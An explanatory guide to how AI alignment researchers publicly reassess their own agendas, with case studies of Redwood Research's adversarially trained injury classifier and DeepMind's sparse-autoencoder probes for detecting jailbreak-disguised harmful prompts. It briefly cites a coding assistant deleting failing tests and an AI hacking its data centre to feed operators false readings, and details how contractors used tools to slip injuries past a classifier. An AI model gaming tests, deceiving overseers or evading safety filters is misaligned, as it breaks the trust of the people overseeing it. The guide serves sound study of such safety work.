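# How AI alignment researchers publicly reassess their own research programmes, and how to judge what they say

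## What a public self-assessment is and where to find one

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one may delete the failing tests. Researchers disagree about how to align systems much more capable than today's and have tried many approaches, some of which have disappointed the people who proposed them. Occasionally, researchers publish an assessment of their own work, concluding that it failed, that they oversold it, that they framed the problem wrongly, or that they were right after all.

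A self-assessment is a public document in which researchers judge how their own approach has gone. A postmortem is a self-assessment written after the work has stopped or changed course. Either may be the only account of why work on a once-popular approach died down, which is useful to newcomers choosing a project and funders choosing whom to support.

### Shared terms

An agenda is a research programme with a stated route by which its results would help make advanced AI safe. The research consultancy Arb Research catalogues the field's agendas in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. One entry covers researchers who look inside neural networks with light, quick tools to solve concrete safety problems, and the compilers estimate its size at 30 to 60 full-time workers. The entry also names Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others,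 so being listed is weak evidence that someone drives the work. A proponent, more narrowly, is a person or team that started, led or publicly argued for an agenda.

A theory of change is the series of steps by which a line of research is supposed to reduce risk. In the same catalogue entry, the steps are roughly that researchers apply their tools to a concrete problem and soon have a way to monitor models, which developers then use to detect, say, a hidden goal. Any step can fail even if the others succeed. For example, the monitor may be ready on time but catch nothing that a cheaper method would have missed.

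Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's internal activity as a short list of components, each ideally a concept that a person would recognise. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported on whether these tools were useful for anything outside interpretability.

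The researchers needed a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning the research method. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They also needed a baseline, the simplest competing method, which a new method has to show an advantage over. They used a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The probe did almost perfectly on the disguised prompts, and the detectors that relied on sparse autoencoders did worse. This is a negative result, meaning that the test could have shown the hoped-for effect but did not.

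A project can disappoint without showing that its approach doesn't work. The nonprofit Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, but it still let some through. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that the team did not think it had demonstrated a negative result, because its own poor training choices could explain the failure.

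An update is a change in how likely or promising someone thinks something is, in response to evidence. For example, the DeepMind team became less excited about improving sparse autoencoders. Candour is how fully a self-assessment discloses what its authors promised, tried, found and left unresolved, including anything unflattering to them. An author who reports a failed experiment but leaves out the announcement that preceded it has been only partly candid.

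### Five kinds of document

Most self-assessments in the field belong mainly to one of these kinds:

- a report of disappointing experiments, such as the one by Smith and colleagues;
- a correction of an earlier overstatement, such as the admission by dmz that Redwood's first post about its classifier had been too positive in tone;
- an organisation's statement that it is changing strategy, such as the one by Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put policy and communications ahead of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations;
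- a theorist's withdrawal of a framing or formalism, such as Alex Turner's remark on AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, that maximising an objective was an improper frame for alignment, an objection he later turned on his own theorems about power-seeking AI;
- a defence against the charge of having done harm, such as the one by Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, who stood by his work on training models from human ratings after critics said that it had hastened dangerous capabilities.

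Sorting self-assessments by kind is useful because each kind needs a different check. Other people can rerun an experiment. A reader can judge a correction by comparing the old text with the new. A change of strategy rests largely on forecasts, such as how fast AI will progress or what governments might do, and no experiment can test those today. When a theorist gives up a framing, the reader has to follow the argument and see whether the theorems themselves are in doubt or only their relevance. A defence depends on what would have happened without the work, and since nobody has data on that, a reader can only weigh the arguments.

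Real documents mix these kinds. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The same document also contains a budget forecast, a list of possible new directions and several pages about unrelated research.

Other documents are borderline cases. Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* opens with his mistakes, among them letting social dynamics distract him from his main aim, so it is more about his habits than his research agenda. Steven Byrnes writes a review every year, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025) he compared his year to wading waist-deep through mud. An advantage of yearly reviews is that the author has to write one whether the year went well or badly. A one-off postmortem exists only because somebody decided to write it, and nobody can count the ones that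 never appeared.

It is harder to say whether verdicts on the whole field count as self-assessments. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) looked back over AI alignment as a whole, and people in the replies were soon arguing about funders' choices. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026) compared the present with the plan as its writer had understood it in 2024 and reported, among other setbacks, that some of the more ambitious technical research had not paid off. Both are self-assessments of a sort, since the writers belong to the community they judge. But they also criticise colleagues, and writers can be much harder on the community's errors than on their own part in them.

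### Where they appear

The first places to look are the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where many of these documents and the replies to them appear. Redwood posted its correction on both. LessWrong has a tag called *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, whose editors ask writers to report their actions and the outcomes, and to evaluate their choices. They keep a separate tag for changes of belief. The postmortem tag covers posts on every topic, including an essay on why the community failed to profit from cryptocurrency, so readers have to pick out the alignment work. The Alignment Forum also gathers the posts in some series on a single page. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* holds the DeepMind interpretability team's reports, including the first update and the negative one on sparse autoencoders, along with an advertisement for jobs in applied interpretability.

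Organisations also publish self-assessments on their own sites, and often repeat them in a shorter form that can lose a qualification. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon of MIRI wrote that policy and communications were likely to be a higher priority than research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dropped the word "likely" and described public communication and policy change as the new top priority. The plan may have become firmer in those three months, or someone may have just shortened the sentence, so it is better to read the longer text first.

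Researchers speak more loosely in podcasts and talks. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, head of the DeepMind team, by saying that the most ambitious vision of Nanda's field was "probably dead". That is Wiblin's summary, and there are better sources for Nanda's own verdict. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems with measurable safety value. Nanda also gave a talk about the change at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which comes with a transcript.

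Some of the bluntest verdicts are in comment threads, which a search for formal postmortems would miss. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee wrote that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee added that this was a personal opinion and that colleagues might see it differently.

### Why many verdicts never become papers

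Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not think their findings suited a paper but thought others might benefit from seeing them in a looser form. The team had used the same form a year earlier in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), a mixture of small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet meet the team's bar for a paper.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports a research paper's claim about the world, whereas a verdict such as "We are going to work on something else" is a decision, and the reasons behind it usually include hunches, half-finished experiments and other groups' results. The main experiments behind a verdict can still become a paper. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders against simple baselines across a range of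 classification problems and was published at a major machine learning conference. Its co-authors included Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who also signed the DeepMind report. The paper followed an informal post, and when it came out the team wrote a second post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reporting that the results were now substantially more negative. Someone who had found only the first post would have had too positive a view of the results.

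Speed is another reason, though people dispute how good a reason it is. Beneath Malo Bourgon's update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why MIRI put its main views on LessWrong instead of submitting them to peer-reviewed journals. Another replied that placing an article in the press takes weeks with a friendly journalist's help, and that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long. A third answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, so it could hardly claim to be short of time. A sharper objection in the same exchange was that experts judge journal articles, whereas the strangers who judge blog posts mostly lack relevant expertise. Still, the objector granted that some points are too small or too obvious to be worth an academic write-up.

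Other self-assessments stay out of journals because journals cannot review secret research. Most of the research that Soares declared a failure in 2020 was non-public, and MIRI warned that its published work did not represent its research as a whole. Most self-assessments are published without peer review, so commenters and readers have to check them.

### Why a proponent's verdict is worth having, and why it needs checking

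Proponents know about failures that outsiders never see. In MIRI's case, nobody else could have reported the failure. The DeepMind team knew how hard it had tried to make its method work. After the first disappointing results, the researchers suspected that they had trained their sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of text, so they retrained them on chat conversations in several ways. That closed about half the gap to the linear probe. An outside critic might have stopped at the first results, and supporters of the method could then have blamed the critic's setup. A negative result is also more convincing when it comes from researchers who hoped the method would work.

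But proponents have reputation, staff and money to lose. In its 2020 statement admitting failure, MIRI also thanked Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, for $4.38 million that year. To its credit, MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. The employee who called a later push the right bet was replying, under an appeal for donations, to a reader who had asked why anyone should give to MIRI over other organisations. The employee had both inside knowledge and a stake in the answer.

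A stake can also lead researchers to judge their past work too harshly. Those who announce a new direction have a reason to make the old one look bad, because that strengthens the case for leaving it. The DeepMind team ended its announcement of the pragmatic turn with a call for others to join. So a harsh verdict on one's own past work deserves some suspicion too, though usually less than a flattering one.

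### The main documents, by date

| Date | Document | What it judges | Kind | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2020 | MIRI, with Nate Soares's verdict | Non-public research begun in 2017 | Change of strategy, with an admission of failure | MIRI's site |
| 25 September 2021 | AXRP, interview with Alex Turner | Objective maximisation as a frame for alignment | Withdrawal of a framing | Podcast |
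| 17 September 2022 | dmz | Redwood's injury classifier | Correction | LessWrong, Alignment Forum |
| 25 January 2023 | Christiano | Training from human feedback | Defence | LessWrong, Alignment Forum |
| 5 January 2024 | Malo Bourgon | Technical research as MIRI's first priority | Change of strategy | LessWrong, Effective Altruism Forum |
| 19 April 2024 | Nanda | Sparse autoencoders, work in progress | Interim report | Alignment Forum |
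| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders on a downstream task | Disappointing experiments | Alignment Forum |
| 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders against baselines | Disappointing experiments | Conference paper |
| December 2025 | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Ambitious reverse-engineering of networks | Change of strategy | LessWrong |
| 2026 | *What just happened?* | The alignment field as a whole | Field-wide retrospective | LessWrong |

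The table has no row for amplification, the idea of using AI assistants to help people supervise stronger AI. Its proponents' verdicts on it are scattered across posts, papers and interviews, so readers have to collect them.

### Questions to ask, in order

1. What did the proponents promise? Find the earliest statement of the aim, whether in a paper, a blog post or a funding appeal, and write it down before reading the verdict. Authors looking back usually restate the aim, and the restated version tends to drift towards what they managed to do.

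2. What did they test? Ask whether the test could have come out the other way, and whether success would have supported the promise. A detector of harmful prompts is a fair test of a tool that is meant to find concepts inside a network; it is a weaker test of whether the tool could expose a model that deceives its makers. Some strategy statements involve no test at all. For those, look for the forecast on which the decision rests.

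3. How far should the result move anyone? Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but not enough to change direction by themselves. Similar disappointments in other groups' work helped to tip the balance. Someone who never expected much from sparse autoencoders has less reason to move than they had, and someone who uses them only to clean up datasets may have almost none, because the team found them helpful for that.

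4. What is missing? Look for the attempts, costs and explanations that a colleague would want to know about. Soares wrote that he could not tell whether MIRI's project had failed through poor execution, the difficulty of the field or flaws in the theory. He was right to admit it, but the gap remains, and it is a large one: the first explanation would leave the idea alive and the last would kill it.

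5. How did others answer? Leave the comments until last, because an early reply can settle a reader's opinion before he or she has formed one. Look on every site that carried the document, since each has its own thread. Replies that bring a new experiment or a counter-argument count for more than applause. Under Malo Bourgon's update, one reader praised MIRI's humility, another claimed that almost as many people distrusted the institute's public statements as trusted them, and a third had found that people usually thought MIRI candid. All of them were talking about MIRI's character, which has little bearing on whether governments will agree to halt AI development.

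## Recovering what was promised: Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research wrote down what it hoped to achieve before it had results, so its injury project suits the first question on the list: what did the proponents promise? In September 2021, about seven weeks into the work, Buck Shlegeris (2021), then Redwood's chief technology officer, set out the aim, the plan and several things that confused him in *Redwood Research's current project*. In 2022 the team published a paper, an upbeat blog post about it and, in September, a much gloomier follow-up. Someone who reads only the follow-up gets an honest verdict but can't see how the target changed.

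### The aim in 2021

Redwood wanted a language model that could continue a piece of fiction without ever describing anyone getting injured. Injury was a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A future AI system might be capable of something its makers want to rule out completely, such as deceiving them, and they might have only a slow and expensive way to recognise it. The team wanted to practise building a fast, cautious substitute for that check.

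The plan had two steps. In the first, a generator would propose continuations of a story, and a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, would estimate the chance that each contained an injury. The system would keep drawing continuations until one looked safe enough. In the second step, the team would train a single model to do the work of both. For the first step, the team wanted a classifier so good that nobody could find a story opening on which the system had a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Filtering was not supposed to reduce quality much, so human judges should prefer the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one about half the time. Once the team knew of no remaining failures, it would offer a bounty to anyone who found one.

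Shlegeris hedged this in two ways. He wasn't sure how literally to take "never", and suggested that the real target might be reliability so high (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) that the team had to invent something to reach it. He also exempted failures that the generator itself did not understand. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads: "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models carried on as though Fil were fine, so Shlegeris did not count the classifier's miss as egregious.

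### How the team built and attacked the filter

Adversarial training is meant to deal with failures so rare that ordinary training never turns them up. People search for inputs that the model gets wrong, the team trains the model on them, and the search starts again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on snippets of fan fiction, each with a three-sentence opening and a one-sentence continuation. Contractors labelled about 166,000 snippets for the first round of training, counting an injury only if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

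The team then collected adversarial examples in three ways:

- contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier;
- GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those into 12,514 more;
- contractors rewrote existing injurious snippets with the help of software, which produced another 4,904.

The software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. A contractor could swap "sword" for something less alarming, see the score drop, and repeat until the snippet passed the classifier.

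The final filter rejected any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.18% chance of describing an injury, which removed more than half of what the generator proposed. Quality barely suffered, and judges preferred the filtered continuations about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. That part of the 2021 promise held up, though Ziegler and colleagues warned that open-ended storytelling may be an unusually easy case, since there are many acceptable ways to continue a story.

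### What the first numbers showed

Without the filter, 2.4% of continuations on ordinary fan fiction contained an injury. With it, the estimated rate was 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. This headline result is easy to misread because it comes from the baseline classifier, which had seen no adversarial examples. The reduction came entirely from ordinary training and a strict cut-off. After all three rounds of attack data, the estimate was 0.002%, but the error bars were too wide for the difference to be meaningful.

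The raw counts make this plainer. The test set held 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline missed two of them and so did the final classifier. To turn such counts into a failure rate for the whole system, the team gave each snippet a weight:

weight = 1 / (share of 100 fresh continuations of the same opening that the classifier accepts)

failure rate = (total weight of missed injuries) / (total weight of accepted snippets)

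Misses are weighted because the system keeps generating continuations until one passes. An opening in the middle of a sword fight may yield one acceptable continuation in fifty, so a miss there counts fifty times as much as a miss on a quiet conversation. Finding one more such miss could raise the estimate a great deal, and Ziegler and colleagues said the true uncertainty was probably larger than their calculated range.

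A test this small could hardly have shown an improvement even if there was one. To compare twenty misses with ten, the team would have needed about a million labelled snippets, which would have cost more than $300,000 at the price given in the first blog post, roughly $10,000 for 30,000 labels.

Results under deliberate attack were better. Contractors using the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the final version. Adversarial training therefore doubled the time an attack took, which is a real gain, but the final classifier was still far from unbreakable.

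The first blog post presented these results cheerfully, reporting that adversarial training had improved robustness to all three kinds of attacker without hurting ordinary performance. It described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training but intends to misbehave later. A reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked, given that attacks took only twice as long. Ziegler, commenting as dmz, wrote that he wished the post had included more of an answer. He had been hoping for more, and thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence.

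The claims for the attack software needed correcting too. According to the blog post, it found failures with about 1,000 times less effort than labelling random snippets would take. The paper gave a factor of 10, from an informal trial in which one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the word-replacement tool and one in three and a half hours without it. A later, more careful comparison of contractors with and without the software gave a factor of about 2. All three figures may be accurate, but only the last two compare the software with what a person would otherwise do, and the last is based on more than one contractor's work.

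### The September 2022 follow-up

Ziegler, who led the adversarial training team, discussed the paper on AXRP in August. The follow-up, published a month later, restated the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion. If anything, Ziegler made the aim sound more ambitious, adding that success would probably have been the first demonstration of ultra-high reliability against a catastrophe that is hard to define formally. He left out the exemption for failures that the generator doesn't understand. The paper had already dropped that exemption and counted any miss where human labellers saw an injury.

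The most serious of the post's three admissions was that the team had missed its goal. Random sampling still turned up failures, and according to the post, adversarial training had not lowered their rate. That last claim is a little harsher than the data allow, because the test was too small to tell whether the rate had fallen. The final classifier's two misses were also borderline. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" last time.

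The follow-up experiments were more damaging. The team had about 6,000 adversarial examples, roughly the number that people wrote or rewrote, excluding GPT-3's paraphrases. To find out what the classifier had learned from them, the team replaced the strict cut-off with 0.5, so that the classifier flagged a snippet only if it rated injury more likely than not. It then left more than 99% of the software-assisted rewrites in the held-out validation set unflagged, although 79% of the rewrites in the training set were labelled injurious.

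The two percentages describe different sets, but Ziegler and colleagues had estimated that 67% of the validation set was injurious, so the classifier was passing many injuries. (They gave 62% for the training set. The gap may come from snippets that labellers marked "Unsure", which the team treated as injurious in training.) Contractors could submit a rewrite only if it scored below 5%, so some version of the classifier had misclassified each of these examples. Training on thousands of them should have raised the scores of similar examples well above 50%, but it did not.

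In about 40 minutes, a team member also used the software to write a much cruder example that fooled the classifier, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the strict filter. The attacker wrote the continuation as well as the opening, so the generator might never have produced it, and the 2021 goal had concerned only openings. But the team had deliberately allowed this because a powerful misaligned system might look for any gap in its filter. A reader later reported that GPT-3 spotted the violence when told to go through the text step by step. The reply was that an attack built against one model will often fail against another, and that what matters is how easily the same tools can break any given model.

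As mentioned earlier, the team also admitted in the follow-up that the first post had been too positive in tone and that the project had not even produced a clean negative result. They added a notice to the first post.

### Bad execution or a bad task?

Ziegler's explanations fall into two groups, and they have different consequences for the method.

Several of the problems were in execution. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and may not have been able to learn much from a few thousand examples. The team told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote hints and ambiguities, and the classifier never trained on failures as blatant as the exploding eyes. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. Ziegler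 suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If he was right, the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes overstates how robust it had become.

The other explanation is that the task let the classifier fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, as with Fil. The catastrophes that worry Redwood come from systems that understand what they are doing, such as an AI that hacks its own data centre and feeds its operators false readings. A bigger model would have missed fewer injuries, but that would have taught the team little about alignment. Ziegler proposed counting only vividly described injuries, and making the end product a generator trained to avoid them. A model that wasn't capable enough to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would be capable enough to avoid doing so.

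The team had seen this problem coming. Shlegeris's exemption in 2021 was meant to deal with it, and Paul Christiano, who proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, had warned during the project that the model would be making honest mistakes instead of biding its time. He guessed that this made the project about half as useful, not a hundredth as useful. The exemption was hard to apply because somebody has to decide when a model "understands", and the team conceded in its paper that it had no good definition. A warning that proponents wrote down and later set aside is one of the more useful things to find in an early document, and the final verdict seldom mentions it.

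The second step of the plan, training a single generator, had a similar history. By the time of the first blog post, the team had decided that this step was not very important, because a filter could do the same job with few extra resources. In September, Ziegler thought a trained generator would have made the better experiment, and the team wrote in a note added to the earlier post that it no longer completely stood by that part of its reasoning.

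### Whether the optimism follows

The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures, but the follow-up gives little evidence for that. In its experiments, the classifier did not learn from its adversarial examples and still failed badly. The one encouraging result was that the attack software seemed strong, which supports using such software to test models. Training can't work if nobody can find the failures, but the result gives little evidence about whether training on them makes a model safe.

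The optimism rests instead on the argument that if a model can cause a catastrophe only because it is competent, it is also competent enough to avoid one, and the right incentives should make that easy. This is plausible, but the injury project did not test it, and Ziegler wrote that it remained to be seen whether things would work out so nicely. The main question is whether training removes the bad behaviour everywhere or only where the trainers look. The project's evidence on this is mildly discouraging, since Ziegler suspected that his classifier had learned to spot the trainers' tricks.

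His claim that the project was not a negative result is half right. The result is negative for this method, which used small models, borderline examples and one update. It can't settle what a better method would do, because the classifier never learned what it was being taught. But any disappointed team can say that, so the claim is more convincing if the team goes on to try a better method and reports what happened.

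### The outside critique and the replies

In spring 2023 an anonymous group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. By their count Redwood had received about $21 million, a third of it for running a shared office, and they thought its research output underwhelming for the money. They called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". They argued that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models robust to attack, and the best image classifiers were still right less than half the time on pictures that had been altered almost imperceptibly. Redwood had chosen a harder problem, in which attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought a better literature review and more conversations with specialists could have saved much of the time and money.

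Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, answered that one could tell this story about any ambitious project after it failed. He said people had advised him against several of his most successful projects on the same grounds. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem and executed it badly, mainly by taking too long to see that its approaches weren't working. The critics replied that they did not object to the choice of problem and would make that clearer.

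Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, wrote that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start. He admitted "important mistakes" but denied that the team had misunderstood the state of the field. The paper's related-work section discusses earlier work in which people attacked text classifiers by hand, but that doesn't show what the team had read in 2021. Steinhardt's later comments partly support the critics. He wrote that some of the slowness came from not knowing the literature, and that the team was once stuck for weeks on a problem equivalent to a standard one.

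Another commenter thought the classifier should be compared not with the image results but with earlier work on text, in which people searched for examples that fooled a model. A Redwood researcher agreed. He had fooled a sentiment classifier from Meta's project of that kind by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the software to fool Redwood's. This was one person's informal test, but it is a reason not to dismiss Redwood's classifier as ordinary.

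The critics are most convincing when they say the forecast was unrealistic. The 2021 goal of no findable failures was far beyond anything achieved before, and the plan didn't explain why a few months of labelling would be enough to reach it. They are less convincing about what follows from this, because a project with a low chance of success can still be worthwhile if the team tests the idea quickly and stops if it fails. Redwood was slow to do this, as Steinhardt pointed out, and his criticism is more useful.

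### What became of the work

Redwood did not repair the injury classifier. When asked why, dmz said that the team could learn faster in simpler settings, and that making all the changes he had listed would have meant starting over. The team moved to small tasks that a computer could check automatically, so it no longer needed slow and costly contractors.

Steinhardt, who also advised on this work, reported the outcome in the 2023 thread. The team stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted, and he thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two. So the better recipe did get a partial trial, and the results were disappointing too. His account is a few sentences in a comment, which makes it easy to miss and too short to show whether the method failed or the team ran out of patience. It should still lower confidence in the September optimism somewhat.

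Redwood turned to interpretability and, according to the critics, was already moving away from it by 2023. Ziegler later joined a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall parts of Redwood's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which is nearly four hours long. Shlegeris was glad to have it as a public record.

### A table to reuse

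The table below lists each claim with its evidence and the later verdict. Readers making one for another project can start by filling in the claims. They can then take the evidence from the paper where there is one, since blog posts tend to overstate results, and enter "none found" as the verdict where nobody returned to a claim.

| Claim | Where it appeared | Evidence | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
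| Nobody will be able to find openings that lead to injuries | Shlegeris, 2021 | Two misses in 2,447 injurious test snippets; a blatant failure in 40 minutes, with a hand-written continuation | The team fell well short |
| Filtering will cost little quality | Shlegeris, 2021 | Judges preferred filtered text about 49% of the time | Stands, for this task |
| The team will train a single safe generator | Shlegeris, 2021 | The team did not attempt it | First "not very important", then a better experiment than the filter |
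| Adversarial training does no harm on ordinary stories | Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | 0.003% failures before, 0.002% after, with wide error bars | It did not help either; the test was too small to show a modest gain |
| Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to break | Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | 13 minutes per successful attack before, 26 after | Much of the gain may come from recognising the attackers' style |
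| The attack software speeds people up tenfold | Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | One contractor, informally | About twofold on weak examples; the team guesses more on blatant ones |
| The work is progress against deceptive alignment | First blog post, 2022 | An analogy between injuries and deliberate catastrophes | Much less progress than the team had hoped; the task rewarded understanding, not good intent |

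## Checking that the test bears on the claim: DeepMind's sparse autoencoder report

Redwood's failure was hard to interpret partly because its classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. The negative report on sparse autoencoders by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind is hard to interpret for a subtler reason. The experiment was careful and the method clearly lost, but people had hoped for several different things from sparse autoencoders, and the experiment is much better evidence about some of those hopes than about others.

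### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the Google model behind most of the results below, the list has about 3,500 entries. A single entry seldom means anything. Many researchers think that models store concepts as directions in the space of possible activations, and that they fit in far more concepts than there are entries by using overlapping directions.

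A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list f, whose entries researchers call latents or features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from f. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest version:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. The matrix W_d works as a dictionary with one direction per feature, and the rebuilt activations ĥ are a weighted sum of the directions whose features are on. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

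loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term grows as more features switch on. Simple versions add up the sizes of the active features, while DeepMind's counts them. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can switch on thousands of features at once and copy h without simplifying anything, while a very large λ leaves only a few features on and makes the copy crude. One of the DeepMind autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B has a dictionary of about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are on for a typical token.

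Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder's features should represent. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and gives the feature a label, such as "mentions of living rooms".

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe does need to know what to look for. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, run the model on them, and train a classifier that computes

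score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for every entry of h. Smith and colleagues call this a dense probe because it can use all the activations. A k-sparse probe does the same arithmetic on just k features of a sparse autoencoder, so a 1-sparse probe relies on a single feature.

Both kinds of probe are evaluated with AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

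### Three separate hopes

In an exchange about the report, Nanda distinguished three hopes that people had for the method.

The most ambitious was a complete decomposition, in which the dictionary would contain every concept the model uses. Someone could then search the dictionary for deception or a hidden goal and be somewhat reassured if they found neither. Researchers sometimes call this plan enumerative safety.

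A second hope was that the concepts would be crisp. A feature labelled "deception" should activate whenever the model is representing deception, and only then. Crisp features could be valuable even if the dictionary had gaps, because people could trust the entries it had.

The third was discovery, or finding what Nanda called unknown unknowns. Since no one has to name a concept beforehand, an autoencoder might find something in a model that nobody thought to look for. Even a rough, incomplete dictionary could sometimes do this.

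Smith and colleagues already doubted the first hope on other grounds. One reason was feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept stays off in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. They were also unsure whether a canonical set of "true concepts" existed. But they reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them.

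### The experiment

For the harmful-intent task, a prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, even if a trick got the model to comply. The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

To make the task harder, the researchers then disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, such as telling it to play a character who answers everything. They also made some dangerous requests harmless by wrapping them in an innocent instruction, such as counting the words in the text. A detector that only responds to alarming words would wrongly flag these requests.

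This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same sort. The main test used a further 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. They came from other collections, including one of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Training covered four jailbreaks, and the test used two others. The defusing instructions also changed, from counting words or ignoring one item in a list to repeating the text in capitals or finding synonyms. Where jailbreaks of the same type differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in training.

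All the probes read the chat version of the model, Gemma 2 9B IT, at layer 20, where probing was most reliable.

### Why the sparse probes should have won

The team did not expect sparse probes to beat dense ones on familiar data, because a dense probe has far more freedom to fit the labels. They hoped this freedom would make it do worse than a sparse probe on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that a probe can learn noise, spurious correlations or the true signal from its training examples. Noise means accidents of the particular examples, and it hardly matters when there are thousands of examples. Spurious correlations are patterns that hold throughout the training sources and nowhere else, and a dense probe can rely slightly on hundreds of them at once. If harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the autoencoder has a feature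 for each of them, a sparse probe should pick out those few features and have little room for anything else.

### What happened

Instead, the dense probe generalised better than the sparse ones. It scored 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes on a single feature could not even fit the training data. With more features, sparse probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team's summary puts the number of features needed at about 20, while in the detailed results five or more largely closed the gap. According to both passages, a gap remained out of distribution.

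The autoencoders retrained on chat data, which closed about half the gap, improved the single-feature probes, and the best of these came close to the dense probe in some cases. The team also tried resetting some features so that they could learn new concepts, and mixing the probe's own harmful prompts into the autoencoder's training text, but these changes to the retraining made no measurable difference. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their setup might be too noisy to show differences between the variants.

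In an experiment that got less attention, the DeepMind team trained a linear probe on ĥ, the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, and compared it with a dense probe, trained on the original activations. On familiar data, the probe on ĥ scored at most about 0.002 lower. On out-of-distribution data, it scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower with a retrained one. So the rebuilt activations lacked something that the dense probe needed to generalise. The team calls the probes on rebuilt activations significantly worse in one place and slightly worse in another. Since the dense probe made almost no ranking errors, a drop of 0.04 or 0.05 is not slight.

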